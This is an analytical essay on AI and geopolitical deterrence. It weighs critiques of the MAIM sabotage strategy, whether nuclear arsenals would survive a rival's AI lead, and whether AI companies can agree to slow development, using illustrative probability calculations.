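Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept much of this. They say the comparison with MAD was a teaching device and the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Within months of their article, the United States was fighting its second war with Iran in a year, which makes the comparison less encouraging.

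MAD and MAIM both depend on leaving something valuable exposed. Schelling wanted cities exposed and missiles protected, but a data centre can be like both. It is valuable to its owner, as a city is, but it may also run the systems the owner would need to defend itself or hit back. If both sides leave their data centres exposed, each may gain by striking first in a crisis.

### Can rivals see enough?

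A state must be able to recognise a dangerous project before it can sensibly threaten it. Jason Ross Arnold argues, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, that AI progress is hard to observe and that a sudden jump in capability could catch states off guard. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar point in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early RAND commentary on the proposal. Mazarr quotes their warning that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

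An invented example shows how often a state might attack the wrong project. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. A rival's intelligence service detects 90 per cent of these, but also raises false alarms over 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, it will raise 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, the service will raise fewer than two false alarms and the same 9 correct ones.

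Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspection and communication would reduce the danger. The proposals answer Arnold's objection if rivals accept inspections, but the point that any race is dangerous does not. A government that wrongly fears its rival can speed up its own work, steal the rival's model or negotiate, and a public commitment to sabotage makes it more likely to attack instead.

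Hendrycks and Khoja think a government would consider sabotage anyway, but that is less certain than they suggest. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use. China would then want to steal American research, and an attack could be counterproductive.

The response may also depend on what officials already believe about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an "AGI". Those who believed that AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise can't show what real officials would do, but bypassing those procedures could remove a chance for somebody to question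 a false alarm.

### Where is the red line?

AI development has no moment as obvious as a nuclear strike, and Wildeford and Delaney fear that a country could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line. If a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation of AI without human involvement, they say, rivals would be justified in stopping them. They also argue that deterrence does not require precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No one has brought down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold for such a response is unknown.

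This shows that a vague threat can work against an unusual and plainly hostile act, but AI research is neither unusual nor plainly hostile. Developers automate it gradually, and Amodei says that AI has begun to help build better AI across the industry. People might stop making the important decisions long before the last human researcher leaves the process. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for fully automated research, so those companies evidently don't consider it off limits.

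Wildeford and Delaney make the related objection that most people see training AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, and observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But it took Hiroshima and years of crises to make MAD sound reasonable. If attitudes to AI change only after a comparable disaster, the change may come too late for MAIM to prevent it.

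According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could act. They reply that most projections put the time at months to years.

In a hypothetical case, a rival needs two months to detect automated research, one month to decide what to do and one month to disrupt it. If superintelligence is a year away when the research begins, the rival has eight months to spare. If it is three months away, the rival finishes a month too late. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before it was stopped could then block any attack on it, so the threat would lose its force when it mattered most.

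Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on earlier red lines with a wider safety margin. This addresses Abecassis's objection, but the earlier the line, the more often ordinary projects will cross it. A state may then attack a project that was never going to threaten it, or wait and act too late against one that does.

### Would a state give up its project?

Even a clear and believable threat of sabotage might fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

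Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful bid for dominance is worth 100, a failed one is worth −10, and holding back is worth 0. If sabotage works with probability s, the bid is worth (1 − s) × 100 − s × 10 on average, so sabotage deters it only if s is above about 91 per cent. If a failed bid were worth −100 instead, sabotage that worked half the time would be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its research. Rivals could also use small interventions to show that they were ready to go further, and if the state ignored every warning, they would at least know its intentions. These benefits fall short of deterrence because the state would still be racing.

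A better reply to Rehman and colleagues is that rivals need not demand that a state give up its whole AI programme. If they object only to fully automated research, the state can comply and still keep its other AI services and the income from them, whereas by refusing it could lose data centres it also uses for those services. Complying would then harm the state much less than an attack, provided it believed its rivals would leave the rest alone. That condition is an important reason for the inspections that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes.

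Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a temporary result, since they want to delay superintelligence for "some years" while states negotiate something more secure. But sabotage might have to succeed repeatedly to achieve that. If each act caused a six-month delay, a five-year delay would take ten of them. With an 80 per cent chance of success each time, the chance that all ten worked would be about 11 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be about 60 per cent.

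### Attribution and reliability

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could reliably identify who was behind an AI-enabled attack, or that sabotage would work as dependably as a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics are judging MAIM as if it were retaliation. A state that sabotages a rival's project isn't responding to an attack, so it doesn't need to identify an attacker, and the risk of sabotage can deter a state from pursuing a project even if nobody would learn who was responsible.

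Their reply answers the narrow objection about attribution, but it is less convincing when sabotage is meant to send a message. If a project's owner blames a failure on a software fault, it learns nothing about its rivals' resolve. If it blames the wrong rival, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing. The proposal for small, escalating interventions therefore needs some attribution, even though simple disruption does not.

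Sabotage has to be more reliable when no retaliation would follow, because a state that expects no punishment has less to lose by trying. In the example above, it had to work more than nine times in ten. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would currently be quite effective, because security at most AI companies is lax, the best data centres are too large to hide underground easily, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Their argument depends on current conditions, and the threat of sabotage gives companies and governments a reason to change them.

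### Could sabotage lead to nuclear war?

The United States has threatened a nuclear response to a major cyberattack, a threat that Wildeford and Delaney trace to the US nuclear posture review of 2018. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this threat as successful deterrence, but it could also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. If China thought that sabotaging an American AI project might lead to nuclear war, it might prefer to risk American dominance. *Against racing to AGI* also warns of nuclear escalation.

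Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value American dominance at −60 and nuclear war at −100. They think an American project has an even chance of achieving dominance, so their expected loss if they do nothing is 30. Sabotage would halve that chance. If sabotage has a probability r of causing nuclear war, the expected loss from sabotage is 100r + (1 − r) × 15, which is less than 30 only if r is below about 18 per cent. This could lead to brinkmanship, in which American leaders try to protect the project by making war seem more likely than that, while Chinese leaders try to show that they would take the risk anyway.

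A milder American threat might not work. Mueller explains that a state losing the race might gladly accept an exchange that damaged both countries' AI projects, since the leader has more to lose. The United States might therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to China's AI industry.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for these dangers. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence, and they think rational states will escalate if nobody creates rules. Even if they are right about who would be at fault, sabotage might not stay limited, because the target country may not see its own project as aggression. The escalation ladder would help if both sides interpreted each step the same way, but India and Pakistan did not in May 2025.

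Sabotage could also become routine without causing a war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Using invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other does, a country gets one point more by choosing sabotage, so both choose it and end up with 1 instead of 3.

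Root finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to his model makes competition worse. Adding shared and accumulating dangers, such as AI that escapes control, makes cooperation possible. His result supports the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states have strong incentives to sabotage each other. But MAIM is supposed to keep the peace through threats that states rarely have to carry out, whereas states in Root's simplest game always carry them out.

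### When several states can intervene

Under MAIM, any rival that considers a project too dangerous might disable it. Having more rivals therefore makes a bid for dominance less likely to succeed but a mistaken attack more likely. The table uses invented figures for three rivals judging a fourth state's project. Each independently has a 5 per cent chance of attacking the project if it is harmless and a 60 per cent chance if it is dangerous.

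| Who decides | A harmless project suffers an attack | A dangerous project suffers an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One rival | 5% | 60% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 94% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 65% |

Requiring two rivals to agree before sabotaging a project would prevent most mistakes and still stop slightly more of the dangerous projects than a single rival would. Real states would probably share some of the same bad intelligence, so the benefit would be smaller. They would also have to trust one another not to act alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together. These might make such a rule practical, but a country would have to accept a switch in its own data centres.

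States with weak AI programmes are a particular problem. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An understanding between the United States and China would not necessarily reassure Russia.

### Alternatives to sabotage

Other proposals are meant to make attacks on AI projects less attractive. Mueller divides the methods into three groups. A state can protect its AI industry or weaken the attacker's forces first. It can threaten to punish an attack. Or it can reassure its rivals and offer them benefits, so that they have less reason to attack.

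Protection, threats of punishment and reassurance each have drawbacks. Protection costs money in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Threats of severe punishment are hard to believe when the attack is small. Reassurance is slow, because governments tend to notice whatever confirms their existing suspicions. The methods also conflict, since a state can't make its data centres as secure as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller would therefore start with measures that interfere little with the other methods, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace covert attacks. He also advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, since its rivals may believe the claims.

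Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-related disasters. He thinks the most likely dangers are a series of separate events, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Destroying a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

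The promise not to attack faces Fearon's commitment problem, and Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. These aims conflict, because if China does the same, each country will know less about the other and the uncertainty that frightened them will remain.

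*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, and also developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

| Proposal | Main way to prevent conflict | Treatment of data centres | Meant to slow dangerous AI projects? |
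|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance | Open to inspection and vulnerable | Yes |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Promise restraint and prepare for attacks | Dispersed, defended and partly hidden | No |
| AGI Rideout | Withstand attacks and counter new weapons | Resilient | No |

Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout seem safer than MAIM if AI advances gradually, because neither requires a government to decide when to attack. But they offer little protection if a rival is about to lose control of a superintelligence, since spare data centres and better defences might not help against it. MAIM provides a way to stop such a project, but only if someone recognises the danger in time.

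Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States hides and hardens its AI projects and commits to massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. If China adopted the same policy, both countries' projects would be protected from sabotage, and neither country could stop the other from building an AI it couldn't control.

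## Would nuclear arsenals still protect a country that fell behind in AI?

A country that failed to stop a rival's AI project would still have any nuclear weapons it owned. The United States and China have them, and other countries with strong AI research either have their own, as Britain and France do, or rely on American protection, as Japan does. If enough of these weapons could survive an attack by an enemy with far better AI, falling behind might harm a country without threatening its survival.

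Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that deterrence may matter more to the outcome than AGI itself. They argue that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds. If it fails, they expect grave danger whoever wins, partly because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### How near to perfect must a first strike be?

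Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a splendid first strike. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs and explained their case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They say an attacker could remove a rival's ability to retaliate by destroying its weapons, disabling the networks that carry its launch orders, or intercepting its missiles in flight.

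Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or 13 per cent, so there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one survives.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors, of 200 | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
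| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything, the attacker would have to fail no more than about once in 3,900 attempts. A smaller arsenal is easier to eliminate. If the attacker were 99 per cent reliable, as before, but faced North Korea's 60 warheads, the chance that at least one survives would fall to 45 per cent.

The table treats each warhead as a separate target, which overstates the chance that some survive if several are based together. If the 200 warheads are on ten submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, an average of two warheads still survive, but the chance that any do is only about 10 per cent. Missile defence also helps the attacker. If a strike destroys 99 per cent of separately based warheads and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the rest, the odds are those in the 99.9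 per cent row.

But one mistake could ruin the whole attack. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival has secretly learned to fool the system that tracks its submarines. The attacker's chance of complete success then can't exceed 90 per cent, however good its weapons are.

Strategists also disagree about whether a few surviving weapons matter. Winter-Levy says most academic theorists think destroying 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view might value a first strike that was far from perfect, so the 87 per cent in the table would not necessarily deter it.

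### Fearon's argument

James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is very unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear state. He includes superintelligence in the term AGI.

He starts with the complexity of the attack. The attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment, using thousands of sensors, missiles and people. Replacing the people with machines only adds hardware and software that can fail. More intelligence doesn't supply missing information either. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in a closed room, an outsider's AI cannot predict it, and a submarine captain could use the same method.

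No one can test such an attack realistically either. Engineers can find and fix faults in an air traffic system because it runs every day, but a disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to hide. An AI might estimate a 99.9 per cent chance of success from a simulation, but the simulation would depend on assumptions that nobody could check. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to trust the AI enough to launch hundreds of warheads.

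Fearon also argues that the defender has many countermeasures, most of which don't require AGI. It can multiply the targets with decoys and keep critical systems disconnected from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't reach them. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and Fearon suggests that a desperate government could do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead to a distant port, and worries about American missile defence seem to be part of the reason.

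The testing argument seems the strongest of these, though it applies more to the attack as a whole than to its parts. A navy can practise tracking enemy submarines for years in peacetime, but it can't practise sinking all of them while other forces destroy every launcher on land. The argument about countermeasures is less reassuring because some of them would be very dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city, for example, would be hard to control, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to deter.

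Fearon also admits that he has no good response to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the leaders who control the weapons. He considers this far-fetched, and doubts that nuclear deterrence would be among the worst problems in such a world. He says that without some limit on what AGI can do, people can always imagine another capability that defeats the latest defence. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish where the limit is.

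### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is full of noise. Modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and instruments that detect disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a country with a large AI lead could build enough satellites to watch the whole ocean. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and some lasers can detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines that the satellites had found.

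Winter-Levy doubts that this would be reliable enough. Drones can't stay at sea for long, and they can't communicate over long distances without giving themselves away. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, adds that AI could steer drones that imitate submarines, so it would also help the side that is hiding.

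A state's nuclear submarines can become easier to find for a while. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, the tracking never became good enough for a splendid first strike, meaning one that destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate.

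Mobile launchers may be more exposed. They are large trucks, and China has paraded some through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training an AI to recognise them. The United States probably also has more satellite data than its analysts can examine. An AI that narrowed the search would reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. Defenders could make the search harder by putting nets over roads, building dummy trucks and moving the real ones under cloud, but it would still be much easier than searching an ocean. This exposure matters more for Russia and China than for the United States, which has no mobile launchers.

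### Breaking into command systems

Winter-Levy finds cyberattack the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Garattoni reports in *Mythos conseguiu invadir “quase todos” os sistemas da NSA* that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser during a controlled test.

Garattoni reports that Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described to The Economist a remark by General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Rudd had apparently said that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no government agency has publicly confirmed this. An opinion article in Persuasion overstates the evidence by presenting the quotation as confirmation by Rudd himself.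 Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) reports that the NSA found several vulnerabilities in its own systems while testing Mythos, which is consistent with Warner's account but doesn't establish how far the model got.

Even if Warner's account is accurate, it doesn't show that Mythos could stop a nuclear launch. Nobody has said publicly which systems Mythos entered, and the NSA was probably testing its own defences, perhaps with access that a foreign attacker would lack. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, by Lalwani's count, and some nuclear powers have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. An attacker would also have to keep its access secret, possibly for years, and could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery.

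A cyberattack that cut leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed and which may order a nuclear response. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system built to pass launch authority down the chain if an attack killed the leadership. A cyberattack might therefore be most useful for delaying retaliation. If launch orders were held up for an hour, the attacker could use that time to look for weapons its first strike had missed.

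### Could a large enough lead overcome these obstacles?

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists possible superweapons that could undermine nuclear deterrence, including a "transparent ocean", a way to locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation. It doesn't explain how to build them. Its stronger argument is that superintelligence would accelerate all military research, so a country might get several such advances at about the same time. A defender might adapt to one but be too slow to adapt to all.

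Part of the case for doubting nuclear deterrence does not depend on AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have warned since 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. Pimpale summarises their 2017 finding that missiles have become far more accurate than in the Cold War. A missile that lands within a few metres of a silo can destroy it with a small explosion and little fallout. Pimpale reports an estimate that such a strike might kill tens of thousands, where older plans would have killed millions. Greater accuracy makes attacks on silos more reliable and might make a president less reluctant to order them, but it doesn't help find submarines.

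Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been impossible mainly because it would cost too much. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, which would give the defender the cost advantage.

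That would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. If the missile released nine convincing decoys, stopping it would take ten interceptors and cost $10 million again.

Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks hard. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies that spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on production and launches. If AI did all their research and administration for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a factor of ten, they would also have to make production about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. But Pimpale argues that much of the price of production comes from design and testing. For example, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000, even though its parts cost a few thousand.

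A smaller saving could still be enough for a country much richer than its rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could win a spending contest even if each missile cost as much to stop as to build. But its rival would see the satellites and interceptors being deployed and would have years to respond.

A software breakthrough might leave the country much less time to adapt, because nothing visible would change if a new AI could find its launchers in data that the United States already collects. Lalwani and Winter-Levy therefore think the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt, and they take seriously the possibility that it will improve very fast. Even then, they expect governments to need time to test the system and change their war plans. Fearon is more confident than they are that deterrence would survive.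 Goldstein and Salib are less sure than either, but point out that the weapons themselves are simple machines with no network connection to hack.

### The fear of losing the deterrent

A government does not know what its rival's AI can do, so it may act on a danger that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual progress. A hidden breakthrough is especially troubling because, if it would leave no visible trace, a lack of evidence can't reassure anyone.

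The safest response is to add submarines, decoys and better-protected communications, though even this can look threatening and start an arms race. Other responses cost less but are more dangerous. A state might drive its mobile launchers faster, which makes accidents more likely, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, which leaves less time to recognise a false alarm.

A country that fell behind might also let more people launch its nuclear weapons, or let a machine do it. Goldstein and Salib describe a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A broken communications link could then start a nuclear war. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

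Letting commanders launch without orders can increase the danger if a government overestimates the chance of a disarming strike. Suppose it thinks that chance is 5 per cent a year and gives ten commanders this authority. If each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of launching by mistake, the combined risk is about 1 per cent. That seems worth accepting if it prevents the strike. But if the true chance of a strike was only 0.1 per cent, the government has created a risk ten times as large as the one it removed.

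The most dangerous belief a government could hold is that its deterrent will work today but not next year. It might then attack the rival's AI projects, or even use its nuclear weapons while it still can. Its alarm could make the stronger side more willing to strike first, the spiral of fear that Schelling described. Fearon thinks a planned attack out of nowhere is unlikely, and worries more about this kind of mutual fear in a crisis.

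Uncertainty could also make governments more careful. A leader who suspects that enemy hackers have entered his own command system, or that half his targets are decoys, has less reason to trust a plan for a perfect first strike. The Modern War Institute considers both effects possible. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders think waiting is safe, and a government that sees its deterrent disappearing does not think it is safe to wait.

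### What an intact arsenal would not prevent

If AI never makes a disarming strike possible, nuclear weapons would continue to protect their owners against invasion and annihilation. Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against being overrun, even though it has less than half of South Korea's population, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which they bid by running a risk of nuclear war, much as in Schelling's brinkmanship.

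North Korea also shows how little this protection covers. Its government has survived, but the country is poor and has little influence on the world economy. A country that fell far behind in AI might likewise keep its territory while its companies lost their markets and its allies turned to other countries. A threat of nuclear war would not be believable at any single point in such a decline. Chinese or American leaders might therefore fear losing the AI race even if they were certain that nobody would ever invade their country.

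An arsenal is also less useful for protecting places outside a country's own territory. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with superior AI to win more proxy wars, because its rivals would not risk their own cities to stop it. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. An ally without nuclear weapons has even more reason to worry, since its safety depends on another country's willingness to fight a nuclear war for it.

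*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a lead of this kind "subnuclear dominance". One of its examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Nuclear weapons might well deter such an attack, because the harm would be enormous. They would be much less useful against a hundred smaller intrusions, each too minor to justify nuclear war and perhaps impossible to trace.

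Subversion is even harder to deter. Fearon expects AGI to make propaganda more effective, but thinks it would mostly increase distrust and division, as social media already has, without letting anyone control what a whole population believes. A badly divided country could still destroy an invader's cities, but it might find it much harder to agree on how to respond to anything less than an invasion.

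## Can companies and AI systems take part in a deterrence relationship?

Nuclear deterrence works between governments that have cities to lose and armed forces to retaliate with. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a company has no territory, no army and no legal right to retaliate. An AI system may have nothing that a rival could threaten.

### What a company can threaten

If one AI company broke into another's computers and ruined a training run, the victim could not lawfully do the same in return. It could sue, call the police, complain to regulators or hire away the attacker's engineers. These responses would do the attacker some harm, but courts are slow, and a fine might not deter a company that expected to win most of the AI market.

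Companies also depend on each other in ways the superpowers never did. Most of them buy chips from Nvidia, and engineers move from one developer to another. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and rents it chips, so it would lose money if Anthropic collapsed. Such ties give companies a reason not to ruin a competitor, but they haven't stopped the companies from racing. A shared supplier is also a single target whose loss would hurt every company that relies on it.

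Governments have much more power over these companies than their competitors do, since a competitor can't force a company to suspend or delay a model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

A company under foreign attack is much like an ally without nuclear weapons. It depends on its government to retaliate, and the attacker may doubt that a president would risk war over a private firm's lost training run.

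The government can't always make companies behave in ways that would help deterrence. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects private firms to resist paying for spare capacity and other protection unless they're convinced they need it. He also points out that they have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment, and that Washington has a smaller voice than they do. A Chinese official trying to judge whether the United States was about to gain a decisive lead might hear a far more alarming answer from American executives than from American diplomats.

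### What state control would change

If the US government took over the leading AI companies, one authority could lawfully order retaliation and could promise restraint for all of them. It could also make bargains that companies might refuse. Under MAIM, for example, states would leave their data centres vulnerable, which Mueller thinks would be politically difficult in the United States because several private firms own the data centres there.

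Nationalisation would also give rivals more to fear. A data centre that serves millions of customers looks less like a military target than one the Pentagon runs. A state project would have little reason to release its models, so the uncertainty that worries Sarah Kreps could get worse.

Some American officials already talk as if the state were in charge of AI development. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes both and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

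The present arrangement also complicates deterrence. The US government has shown that it can stop a release, so China may reasonably hold it responsible for what American AI companies do. But the US government does not direct the companies' daily work and may not know about a dangerous experiment until it goes wrong.

### Decisions left to one person

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power at AI companies, whose heads, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, can each decide to release a model that might eventually help harm millions of people.

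She also explains where the comparison fails. A nuclear launch kills people directly, within about half an hour, but the worst harm from a released model comes later, when someone uses it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, for example. Threatening the executive would not necessarily deter that person, whom the executive may never have heard of.

The two decisions also differ because an executive who holds back a finished model loses customers to whichever company releases one first, while a president who doesn't launch today usually loses nothing and can decide again tomorrow. Unlike presidents, company heads answer to boards, but boards can be a weak check. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge within five days.

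### Can companies agree to slow down?

Companies that can't threaten each other might still restrain each other by agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among American AI developers that they may soon have to slow down, although any company that did so alone would risk falling behind. The developers have tried several times to solve this problem since July 2026.

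| Step | What companies committed to | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Nothing | None |
| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators | Each company's word |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Follow-up meeting, December 2026 | Dates for carrying out the accord | No legal penalty |

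The pacing letter came from employees. It had 1,134 signers when it appeared, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later passed 1,200. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Its signers could therefore go on working as before. OpenAI had already gone a little further in June, when it called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

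In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate with each other, and that this coordination eventually extend to authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them and give them the same access as employees, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

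Governments were less welcoming. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This resistance matters because Amodei himself thinks regulation would work better than voluntary pacing, since it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

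Critics also distrust the motives behind the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and observes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new competitors that can't afford to comply. Even if both criticisms are right, a slowdown could still be a good idea, because a rule that protects its author's market share can also protect the public. But that conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than the company that benefits write the rule.

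Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together face a legal problem. Lawfare discusses a developer's offer to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same. A joint pause like this might be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but it is also the one most likely to break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products. A government could remove the legal risk by explicitly protecting such agreements or by ordering the pause itself.

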